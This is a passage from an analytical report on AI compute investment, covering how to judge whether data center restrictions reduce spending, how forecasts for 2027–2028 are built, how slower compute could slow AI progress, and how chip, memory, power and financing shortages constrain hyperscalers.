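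Companies can also sign contracts faster than legislatures can pass laws. Alphabet's spending commitments rose by nearly $500 billion between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026), and by another $113 billion over the next three months, roughly tripling in half a year. About $200 billion of the June total was short-term, as much as Alphabet expects to spend on capex in all of 2026. Not all of the commitments are for compute.

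At the end of June, Alphabet already owned $122.8 billion of assets that it had not yet put into service, mostly servers, network equipment and data centers still being assembled or built. That was about half the original cost of the technical infrastructure it had running. Even if Alphabet had stopped buying that day, its compute could have kept growing for months or years as it finished these projects.

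### What would show that a policy worked

A fall in spending after a policy takes effect is weak evidence that the policy worked, because spending changes for many other reasons. The late deliveries that lowered Microsoft's forecast for 2026 also left its third-quarter spending at $45.2 billion instead of the $50 billion it had expected, according to UDN. If a moratorium had begun in July, that shortfall of about 10% could have been mistaken for its effect.

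Growth rates are just as unsteady. Alphabet's capex was 107% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, 100% higher in the second and 114% higher in the third, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A law that took effect in April would have appeared to slow the growth of Alphabet's spending, and one that took effect in July to speed it up. Pressure from investors could also change a company's spending. CNA reported that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in late trading after the company said in October that it had spent $9 billion more cash than its business generated. If Alphabet cut its spending plans after that, people could easily credit a policy introduced in the same month.

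Better evidence starts with a policy that has a clear date. Analysts need to know when companies first heard of the policy as well as when it took effect, because companies may rush to sign contracts or get permits before a deadline. Spending then rises before the policy takes effect and falls afterward, so a before-and-after comparison exaggerates the effect. The comparison can also understate it. Capital spending in the first six months may mostly reflect contracts that companies had already signed, so a policy that works could at first appear to do nothing.

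The second requirement is a comparison group, meaning similar places or companies that the policy did not cover. Suppose two regions each attract $10 billion a year in investment. One introduces a restriction, and its investment grows to $12 billion while the other's grows to $16 billion. If investment would otherwise have grown equally in both, and the restriction did not affect the second region, it reduced annual investment in the first by $4 billion. Comparing only the first region's investment before and after the restriction would have shown a $2 billion increase.

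Leakage can make this comparison misleading. Suppose both regions would have reached $16 billion without the restriction, but it moved $4 billion from one to the other, leaving them at $12 billion and $20 billion. The $8 billion gap is twice what the restricted region lost, even though the two regions' combined investment has not changed. An analyst therefore has to look for the missing investment in neighboring places, in other companies and in other forms such as rented capacity. If it has gone to the comparison group, that group no longer shows what would have happened without the policy.

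Analysts also have to choose what to measure before they see the results, because someone who chooses afterwards among dollars, chips, gigawatts and operations can usually find one that fell. They should measure investment in dollars and AI capacity in chips or operations.

These requirements are hardest to meet for the policies that would matter most. Analysts can compare a county that restricts development with hundreds of others, but developers can easily move to those other counties. A worldwide limit would be hard to avoid by moving, but it would leave no unaffected country for comparison. Analysts would have to rely on forecasts from before the limit, which can be wrong by a wide margin. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined guidance for 2026 by about a tenth within the year, though no new limit on compute forced them to change it, so a worldwide policy with an effect of that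 size could go unnoticed.

### A data center that moves to another state

If a company fails to get a permit for a data center in one state and builds it in another with the same chips, the first state loses the whole project, so its restriction has a large local effect. This is relocation under the definitions above. Leakage is 100%, and the restriction has not slowed national or world compute investment.

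The move may still cause a delay. If the company needs an extra year to get permits and power in the second state, the compute comes online a year late. The delay may not appear in capex, because the company may have to pay for the chips on the original schedule and keep them in storage. Or it could install them in an existing building while it waits, and the country would lose little or no computing time. Companies with large supply agreements have a strong reason to look for such a building, since they must pay for the chips either way.

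The second site may also cost more, for example because it needs a longer power line. The company would then spend more on the same amount of compute, so a restriction meant to reduce investment would slightly increase it.

Tracking only this company can also give a wrong estimate of total investment. If the supply of power limits data center construction in the second state, the new data center may take electricity that another developer was going to use. If that developer finds no other site, national investment falls by the size of its project, even though the company that moved built everything it had planned.

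## How AI compute investment is forecast

An estimate of how much a policy slowed compute investment can be no better than the forecast of what investment would have been without it. In late 2026, most published forecasts for 2027 lay between $1 trillion and $1.6 trillion, and much of that gap arises because forecasters count different companies. For the largest US companies alone, several forecasts fall between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion, while repeating 2026's growth in 2027 would give about $1.3 trillion. All of these could be too low, since Wall Street analysts at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026 underestimated that year's hyperscaler spending by roughly a quarter to a third.

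### Adding up company guidance

The simplest forecast adds up the spending that companies have announced. An analyst takes the midpoint of each company's range, converts fiscal years to calendar years, and estimates a figure for any company that has not given one. In February, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) raised its estimate of spending by the top five hyperscalers to about $750 billion, after Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had announced far more spending than analysts expected. By August, analysts expected Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to spend $799 billion, according to Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). If both figures cover the same companies, the February estimate was about 6% below the August one.

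Companies' spending guidance is fairly accurate for the current year because they have already ordered much of what they will buy. Even so, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their 2026 guidance by about a tenth during the year. Guidance for the following year is much less useful because analysts have to turn vague promises of higher spending into numbers.

### Extending the trend to 2027

One forecasting method assumes that spending will grow at the same rate in 2027 as in 2026. The four largest companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so their spending is growing by a factor of 730 / 410 = 1.78. Multiplying $730 billion by 1.78 gives about $1,300 billion for 2027.

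Other reasonable growth rates give lower forecasts for 2027. Using 2025's growth rate of 66% gives $1,210 billion, and using Epoch AI's longer-run rate of 72% a year gives $1,260 billion. The forecast is also sensitive to the 2026 total, which is used both as the starting point and to calculate the growth rate. Without Microsoft's change in lease accounting, the 2026 total would be about $15 billion higher and the 2027 forecast more than $50 billion higher.

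*Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, from the asset manager Vanguard, has a series long enough to test the method. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what an analyst would have predicted for each year by assuming that the previous year's growth would repeat.

| | Trend forecast | Spending | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 177 | 159 | 11% too high |
| 2023 | 193 | 154 | 25% too high |
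| 2024 | 149 | 241 | 38% too low |
| 2025 | 377 | 416 | 9% too low |
| 2026 | 718 | 777 (estimate) | 8% too low |

The method works well while growth is steady but fails when growth changes direction. Its forecasts were too high when spending dipped in 2023, and it then failed to predict the start of the AI boom. Its forecasts also become implausible within a few years. If spending kept growing at 78% a year, the four companies would spend more than $7 trillion in 2030.

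### Counting what suppliers can deliver

Forecasters can also start with chipmakers' expected revenue. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs report, starts with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future data center revenue. It assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of spending on AI computing hardware, uses that share to estimate total hardware spending, and then adds the cost of the buildings and power supply that the hardware would need.

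Under the forecast's assumptions, one GPU and its share of the server cost $80,500 and draw 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 kilowatts with cooling and losses. A data center costs $15 million per megawatt. If that price applies to the full 3.6 kilowatts, space for the GPU costs $54,000. The average is about $46,000 because 15% of the space required in 2026 already exists. New power supply at $2,500 per kilowatt adds $9,000. Each dollar spent on computing hardware therefore requires about 68 cents for buildings and power.

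In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, AI capex is $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, and totals about $7.6 trillion over the six years. They present these figures as a way to test assumptions, not as a forecast. The useful life of chips matters most, because replacing them earlier or later than assumed could change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars. Cheaper chips would reduce spending only if buyers didn't use the savings to buy more compute.

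The *Compute Forecast* accompanying AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, starts with the chip area that factories can produce. In the last year of its projection, factories produce enough area for 25 million chips the size of Nvidia's H100. Each chip performs 2.4 times as many operations as an H100, so the output equals 60 million H100s. At $15,000 per H100 equivalent, that comes to $900 billion, close to the projection's total of $1 trillion for AI data centers.

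Other analysts count data centers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual projects, expects 38 gigawatts of US capacity to come online in 2027. Above-ground construction has already begun on 22 gigawatts of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers and neoclouds to add 32 gigawatts that year and puts AI capex at $1.6 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *People, Power And Politics* (2026). That is $50 billion per gigawatt, close to Foxconn's estimate of $47 billion.

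Forecasts based on data center construction are too high when analysts trust announcements. Companies have announced 300 gigawatts of US data center capacity for 2027–2030, but the consultancy Rystad Energy expects them to complete only 121 (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). Counting chips is more reliable in the short run because chip factories take years to build. But this method is accurate only if buyers take everything the factories make, and a forecast in dollars also depends on chip prices.

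Goldman Sachs economists have used supplier data to check the companies' own figures. They measured how far the gross profits of companies exposed to the buildout exceeded what analysts had projected in 2022, and separately examined official investment and trade statistics. Both approaches put AI investment at around $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including just under $600 billion in the United States.

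### Working back from revenue and borrowing

A company can spend only what it earns, borrows or raises from shareholders, so analysts can estimate how much money is available. In Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026), JPMorgan's strategists forecast $1.4 trillion of AI-related capital spending in 2027. They expect companies to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds, $65 billion from riskier debt and $25–35 billion from asset-backed securities. The remaining $850 billion or so would come mostly from the companies' own cash and other investors. This remainder is approximate because companies raise money for data centers years in advance, and the strategists say that funding in 2027 "is really for 2028".

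The credit rating agency Moody's expects the five largest hyperscalers (including Oracle) and CoreWeave to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly over $1 trillion in 2027. The six companies generated $644 billion in cash flow after dividends in the year to June 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Most of them can take on more debt, but Moody's analysts think higher financing costs could eventually restrain the weaker ones. Bank of America similarly expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they take in, according to LaC News24 (2026).

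Stephen Brown, an economist at the research firm Capital Economics, bases his forecast on the revenue needed to justify investment. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026), he estimates that major AI companies would need $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify current capital spending. He considers that very unlikely, so he expects investment to ease.

These calculations rest on revenue forecasts that are at least as uncertain as the spending forecasts. OpenAI expects its yearly revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Even if it does, the company's cumulative revenue of $840 billion would not quite cover the $856 billion it plans to spend on compute. Investors would have to pay the difference and all other expenses. How long they will do so depends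 on their confidence, which forecasters can't determine from the company's accounts.

### Growth models, surveys and forecasting platforms

Economists can also calculate how much investment would be worthwhile, regardless of what companies plan. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, describes a model that does this. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute allows AI systems to do more of the tasks that people now do. This raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical social planner chooses each year's investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

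*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about fifty times what the five largest US companies spent. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so spending enormous sums to automate their work sooner could be worthwhile. Potlogea and Ho then added uncertainty about how much AI can automate, and assumed that developers capture only part of the benefits of their research. These changes reduced initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual investment. They are not sure what explains the remaining gap. One possibility they mention is that investors expect future regulation or taxes.

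Epoch AI advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions. The model also leaves out prices, interest rates and competition between companies, all of which affect how much companies invest. Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, using observed investment and a model of rare productivity booms to infer how much growth investors must expect.

Surveys collect individual estimates and report the average or median. The Wall Street consensus is a survey of analysts who follow the companies. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus instead ask how likely an outcome is, for example that the four companies will spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, and later score each participant against the result. They can also ask what companies would spend if a country banned new data centers, but nobody can check those answers unless the ban happens. When forecasters all rely on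 the same company guidance, they tend to make the same mistake, and averaging does not remove it.

### What forecasters expect for 2027 and 2028

Published forecasts differ in large part because they count different spending. The market researcher TrendForce counts nine companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). The bank UBS estimates AI capex across the whole industry, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). S&P Global Ratings gave its figure in a report on Oracle, SpaceX and the four largest companies, summarized in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). The research firm Gartner uses the broadest measure, all spending on AI infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53%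 to $2.4 trn in 2027*. The table is in billions of dollars.

| Forecaster | Coverage | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | All AI infrastructure | 1,563 | 2,397 | 53% |
| Morgan Stanley | AI capex | not given | 1,600 | not given |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | 957 | over 1,500 | 60% |
| UBS | All AI capex | 1,000 | 1,400 | 40% |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capex | not given | 1,400 | nearly 100% |
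| S&P Global Ratings | Report on six US companies | not given | over 1,300 | not given |
| Trend of 2025–26 | Four largest US companies | 730 | 1,300 | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | about 800 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Bank of America | Hyperscalers | not given | up to 1,163 | not given |
| Analysts' consensus | Hyperscalers | 777 | about 1,100 | 42% |
| Moody's | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over 800 | over 1,000 | not given |

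The forecasts differ less when they are limited to the largest companies. UBS attributes 80% of its total to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which would be about $1,120 billion in 2027. The four largest companies account for roughly 76% of TrendForce's total for 2026. If they keep that share in 2027, TrendForce's forecast implies at least $1,140 billion for them. Both figures are close to Bank of America's $1,163 billion and the analysts' consensus.

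Most forecasters therefore expect growth to slow in 2027 even without a new policy. Bloomberg reports that Entext, a London research firm, expects it to fall to around 25%. The choice of forecast can decide whether a policy appears to work. If a law took effect in January 2027 and the four companies spent $1,150 billion that year, spending would be 12% below the trend, which would suggest the law had reduced it, but 26% above the roughly $910 billion implied by Entext's growth rate.

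The forecasts show a much sharper slowdown in 2028. UBS expects $1.5 trillion, only 7% more than in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow by 12%, according to China National Radio's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026). JPMorgan's strategists expect spending to level off. They forecast $7 trillion from 2027 through 2031, which averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as in 2027. The consensus in Vanguard's series stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, instead envisions the industry spending several trillion dollars a year on infrastructure by 2028 or 2029, as Wachter and Wachter note.

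Most of these banks forecast that investment will plateau for financial reasons, so a plateau in 2028 would by itself be poor evidence that restrictions introduced in 2027 had worked.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

Analysts' consensus forecasts of hyperscaler capex have been too low three years in a row. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, but capex grew by more than 50% in each year. In Vanguard's series, growth was 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, so a forecast of 20% growth would have put spending 23% below its actual level in 2024 and 30% below in 2025.

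Analysts then repeatedly raised their forecasts for 2026. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Goldman Sachs, Finviz's *AI Overdrive* (2026) and Dow Jones, which may cover slightly different groups of companies.

| Time of forecast | Consensus for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before third-quarter results, autumn 2025 | 465 |
| December 2025 | 527 |
| Before fourth-quarter results, early 2026 | 540 |
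| After most of those results | 667 |
| August 2026 | 799 |

The autumn 2025 forecast of AI compute investment was 42% lower than the August 2026 forecast, and the early 2026 forecast was still 32% lower. In December 2025, analysts expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of that year the four largest companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

Dow Jones reported in August that analysts had raised their forecasts for 2027 even more, by 183% on average since their first estimates and by 266% for Alphabet. The average revision over the past decade was 33%. Analysts' forecasts were thus usually too low even before the AI boom, though by much less.

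Rising prices explain part of the recent underestimates. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, and EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists higher equipment costs among the reasons budgets are growing. Gartner also cites memory prices. To that extent, analysts underestimated the price of compute rather than the amount companies would buy.

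Forecasts may not continue to be too low. Three years of one boom are a small sample, and analysts who learned from them to expect more could overshoot when growth ends. But this record is a reason to doubt the predicted plateau in 2028, since analysts have already forecast several slowdowns that did not come. It also makes the consensus forecast a poor baseline for judging policy. If a restriction had reduced spending by 10% in 2025, spending would still have far exceeded the consensus, and a comparison between them would have missed the effect.

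### Which forecasts include policy

Every forecast includes assumptions about policy, usually unstated. A trend from 2025 to 2026 reflects the laws in force in those years, and companies account for the rules they expect when they give guidance. If analysts have lowered a forecast because they expect a restriction, comparing later spending with that forecast will understate the restriction's effect.

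Few of the financial forecasts give new policy an explicit role. UBS said it would reconsider its figures if AI developers' revenue grew more slowly, customers used less of the available cloud capacity, algorithms needed much less compute, AI models stopped improving with investment, or financing tightened. None of these is a government decision, though policy could cause some of them. Morgan Stanley discusses politics as a risk to its forecast. It expects no federal pause, partly because the president would probably veto one, and thinks state decisions on permits, grid connections and electricity rates matter more.

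Rystad Energy's forecast of US data center capacity includes a moratorium scenario. It expects 177 gigawatts at the end of 2029, or about 170 gigawatts (4% less) if Texas introduces a pause on permits and current pauses last another year beyond September 2027. Most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030. The effect is small because only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built still needs approval. Ordinary construction delays matter more because they already push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year.

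This forecast covers buildings, and spending could respond differently because companies can still buy chips for their existing data centers. Analysts at BMI expect moratoria to reduce hyperscalers' capital spending, but think other measures, such as requiring data centers to generate their own power, could increase it. They consider 2027 construction schedules settled. Analysts at the bank Nomura likewise see more risk for projects planned for 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026).

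Lee and Greenbaum treat slow permits as one of several bottlenecks, along with shortages of power, workers and equipment. In their base case, bottlenecks delay construction but don't reduce the total much. Investment could fall if so many projects stalled at once that investors began to doubt whether the revenue would arrive in time. A restriction could then reduce spending well beyond the projects it covers, but Lee and Greenbaum do not estimate how severe it would have to be.

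In the GATE model, users can cap large training runs or tax hardware and compare the results with a simulation without the policy. Because the model's investment figures are so far from reality, the comparison is useful mainly for studying how such policies work, not for estimating how much they would reduce investment.

### From slower compute to slower AI progress

Slower investment matters partly because it might slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how strong this effect is. The paper measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the agent completes half of the time. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

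Their model consists of two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

In the second, algorithms improve faster when developers use more compute *E* for experiments, though new improvements may become harder to find:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

When compute grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, it follows that

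growth rate of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of research compute

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Compute affects progress by allowing larger training runs and more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, so the time horizon grows almost as fast as compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven.

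Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and compared it with the time horizons of OpenAI's models. Both grew at nearly constant rates. This fits the theory but can't prove it, because anything else that grew steadily over those years could also explain the longer time horizons, and the data include no slowdown in compute growth to test the theory against.

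Whitfill and colleagues therefore also examined Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models that each use the same algorithms but vary in training compute. If the theory is right, each doubling of training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

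One estimate of how slower compute growth would delay AI progress uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute grows at about its earlier rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI agents would then complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the required progress falls in the slow period. Delays would also be longer if the returns to compute diminish, and there are some signs of this in the largest models. In that case, week-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

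OpenAI has since raised its projections. It gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and a July presentation projects $856 billion by the end of 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a figure of $750 billion in July. The delays Whitfill and colleagues calculated are therefore out of date, and probably too long if the extra money keeps compute growing quickly for more years. If OpenAI only spends the money earlier, growth could slow even more sharply afterward. The new totals also include the cost of running models for customers, which the study leaves out.

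The most disputed assumption is that research can't speed up much without more compute. If AI systems could quickly improve algorithms on existing hardware, progress could continue or even accelerate without more compute, but the model excludes this possibility. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With plausible values, halving the growth of compute then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

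The link is also weaker when measured in dollars, because each dollar buys more compute every year. Suppose a policy cuts the growth of research spending from 60% to 30% a year, while the compute each dollar buys grows by 35% a year. Compute would then grow by about 76% a year instead of 116%. In the model, the doubling time of the time horizon would rise from seven months to between nine and ten, rather than doubling to 14. The model assumes that research compute grows at the lower rate, so the effect would be smaller still if companies responded by moving compute from customer services to research.

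## Limits on investment that do not come from policy

Even without new restrictions, companies cannot buy all the AI compute they want. In the autumn of 2026, chip packaging, memory and gas turbines were in short supply, and the memory shortage may last until 2028 or later. Borrowing had become expensive for heavily indebted companies, though not for Microsoft. Demand was still growing fast, but investment could fall sharply if AI earns less than investors expect. A policy reduces a company's investment only if it restricts that investment more than these limits already do.

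### Microsoft's late deliveries

Supply limits can keep a company's capex below what it expected to spend. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in its third quarter of 2026, although it had expected to spend $50 billion. Jonathan Neilson, its head of investor relations, said that outside providers had delivered some capacity late and that Microsoft's plans had not changed, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. These providers rent out GPUs. If a rental counts as a finance lease, its full value enters Microsoft's capex when the lease starts, so a short delay can move billions of dollars into another quarter.

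Other evidence supports this explanation. Microsoft's change in lease accounting cannot have caused the shortfall, because the company announced the change together with the $50 billion forecast, as CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026) reports. Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment, which exclude finance leases, doubled to $39.4 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). The rest of its capex fell to $6 billion, from about $15 billion a year earlier. The accounting change probably explains part of that drop, but late rentals would also lower the figure. Microsoft also cut its 2026 forecast by almost exactly the missing amount, and it expects the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027.

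Freedom Bunker also reports that new commercial contracts were 12% lower than a year earlier and that the backlog of signed business stayed at about $677 billion, which could mean that demand was weakening. But one very large contract can swing these figures, and the backlog was still 73% larger than a year before. *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% and that the company expected growth of 49% to 50% in the next quarter. These figures are more consistent with a late delivery than with Microsoft quietly cutting back its investment.

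It is less clear what delayed the providers. Mint mentions electricity shortages and local opposition as obstacles for AI data centers in general. If a town had refused a provider a permit, policy would have been part of the cause. The delays did not affect all providers equally. CoreWeave, whose main customers include Microsoft, said in November that it would deliver infrastructure sooner than planned, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

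### Chips and memory

Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that all AI customers work with the company and that demand for its advanced packaging exceeded supply, even though it adds a lot of capacity each year, according to the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews (2026). Packaging joins processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply them with data quickly. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* explains that a packaging shortage can delay deliveries even if the chips are ready. Customers can turn to a rival technology from Intel, which is preparing to expand production for their 2027 products.

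TSMC is working on nearly 20 new plants, but it left its 2026 capital spending budget at $60–64 billion in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Before expanding, TSMC checks whether buyers can use the chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it had sent staff to the United States to inspect cloud companies' data centers and power supply, and that the staff had reported good progress. This is some evidence that chips were scarcer than buildings for the largest buyers, though the staff may have seen mainly what customers chose to show them.

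Memory is likely to stay scarce into 2028. Samsung has sold all the HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, that it will make in 2027. It expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue into the next, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). The next generations of HBM need larger chips with more metal layers, so each chip takes up more factory capacity. Samsung is also moving production from ordinary memory to HBM, which makes ordinary memory scarcer too.

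SK hynix, the other large Korean manufacturer, says its memory is "effectively sold out" through 2029, and CNews reports that the company thinks the shortage could last until 2030. But the 2029 claim includes sales still under negotiation, while signed long-term contracts cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). Memory makers also have an interest in predicting shortages, because customers who expect a shortage sign longer contracts.

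Given current prices, memory is almost certainly scarce now. SK hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, a margin of 80%. Its customers paid almost five times what the memory cost to make and sell. Such a shortage limits how much compute companies can install, but it can increase how much they spend.

### Power, grids and construction labor

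Manufacturers of power equipment have also sold much of their future production. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, expects to have at least 130 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract by the end of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026). That is more than the 121 gigawatts of US data center capacity that Rystad Energy expects companies to complete between 2027 and 2030, though GE Vernova also sells to utilities and other countries. Its $197 billion order backlog equals about four years of revenue at the 2026 rate.

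Electricity grids and power plants have reached their limits in some parts of the United States, and a few places have stopped new data centers for that reason, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). Because this shortage is regional, a developer can look for a site with spare power or build its own plant, whereas moving would not help with a worldwide memory shortage. Power is also not the main limit for every company. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that almost all of its power was already online or had permits, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

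A shortage of construction workers can delay a data center that has chips and power. It is one of the bottlenecks Lee and Greenbaum identify, and it may explain some of the ordinary construction delays in Rystad's forecast. But crews can move between sites, so if one state stopped construction, its electricians might help finish data centers in another.

The plants below will ease the shortages of chips and grid equipment before they ease the shortage of memory. Their opening dates come from NOWnews for TSMC and from Asianet Newsable for the grid equipment.

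| New plant | Production starts |
|---|---|
| TSMC, new 3-nanometer chip factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC, second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Trench, high-voltage grid equipment in Charlotte, North Carolina | Late 2027 |
| TSMC, a further 3-nanometer factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC, second factory in Japan | 2028 |

### Who can still raise money

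Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates minus its capital spending. While it is positive, the company can build data centers without borrowing. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's free cash flow was $18.6 billion, Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, and Meta's was also negative.

The five largest US spenders together no longer generate enough cash to cover their investment, although Microsoft still does. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated a combined $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capex. This was their first such deficit in data going back to 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026). A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. They have already cut share buybacks by 83%, and ending dividends and the remaining buybacks, which totaled only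 about $50 billion over the nine months, would free up less than a tenth of what they spent on capex.

They have filled the gap by borrowing. By November 4, the five companies had sold more than $370.7 billion of bonds in 2026, about a fifth of all US bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts $296 billion, probably because it includes fewer deals, but even that exceeds its full-year forecast of $250 billion. The bank expects $440 billion in 2027, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026).

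ANI's *Global AI Debt Reaches USD 687 Billion Amid Infrastructure Expansion* reports that Goldman's analysts think market saturation will limit AI debt more than the cost of borrowing will. An investor who already holds a lot of AI debt may refuse to buy more even at a higher interest rate. Goldman also estimates that the five hyperscalers have already committed to $1.9 trillion in purchases, excluding leases, of which $685 billion falls due by the end of 2027.

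Finance limits companies with weaker credit more tightly. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds at the end of October and received orders for about $115 billion, according to Globes. S&P warned that it might lower Meta's credit rating. S&P expects Meta to spend $71 billion more than it generates in 2027, a forecast Meta disputes. Meta has announced that it may sell up to $97.5 billion of shares. Oracle has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in further AI financing through its fiscal year 2030, CNA reports, and expects its capex to peak by fiscal 2028. Of the five companies, Oracle comes closest to planning its investment around a financial limit.

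Neoclouds are under the most pressure. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October their price had fallen so far that the yield was 15%, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. Insuring the company's debt against default cost about 1,200 basis points, or 12% of the insured amount per year, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. Traders convert such a price into a probability of default with the approximation

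1 − e^(−*sT* / (1 − *R*))

where *s* is the yearly cost, *T* the number of years and *R* the share of their money that lenders recover after a default. With a cost of 12%, five years and a recovery of 40%, a common assumption, the result is 63%. This is close to the 60% from ICE Data Services in The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. The true probability is probably lower, because the price includes extra pay for bearing the risk.

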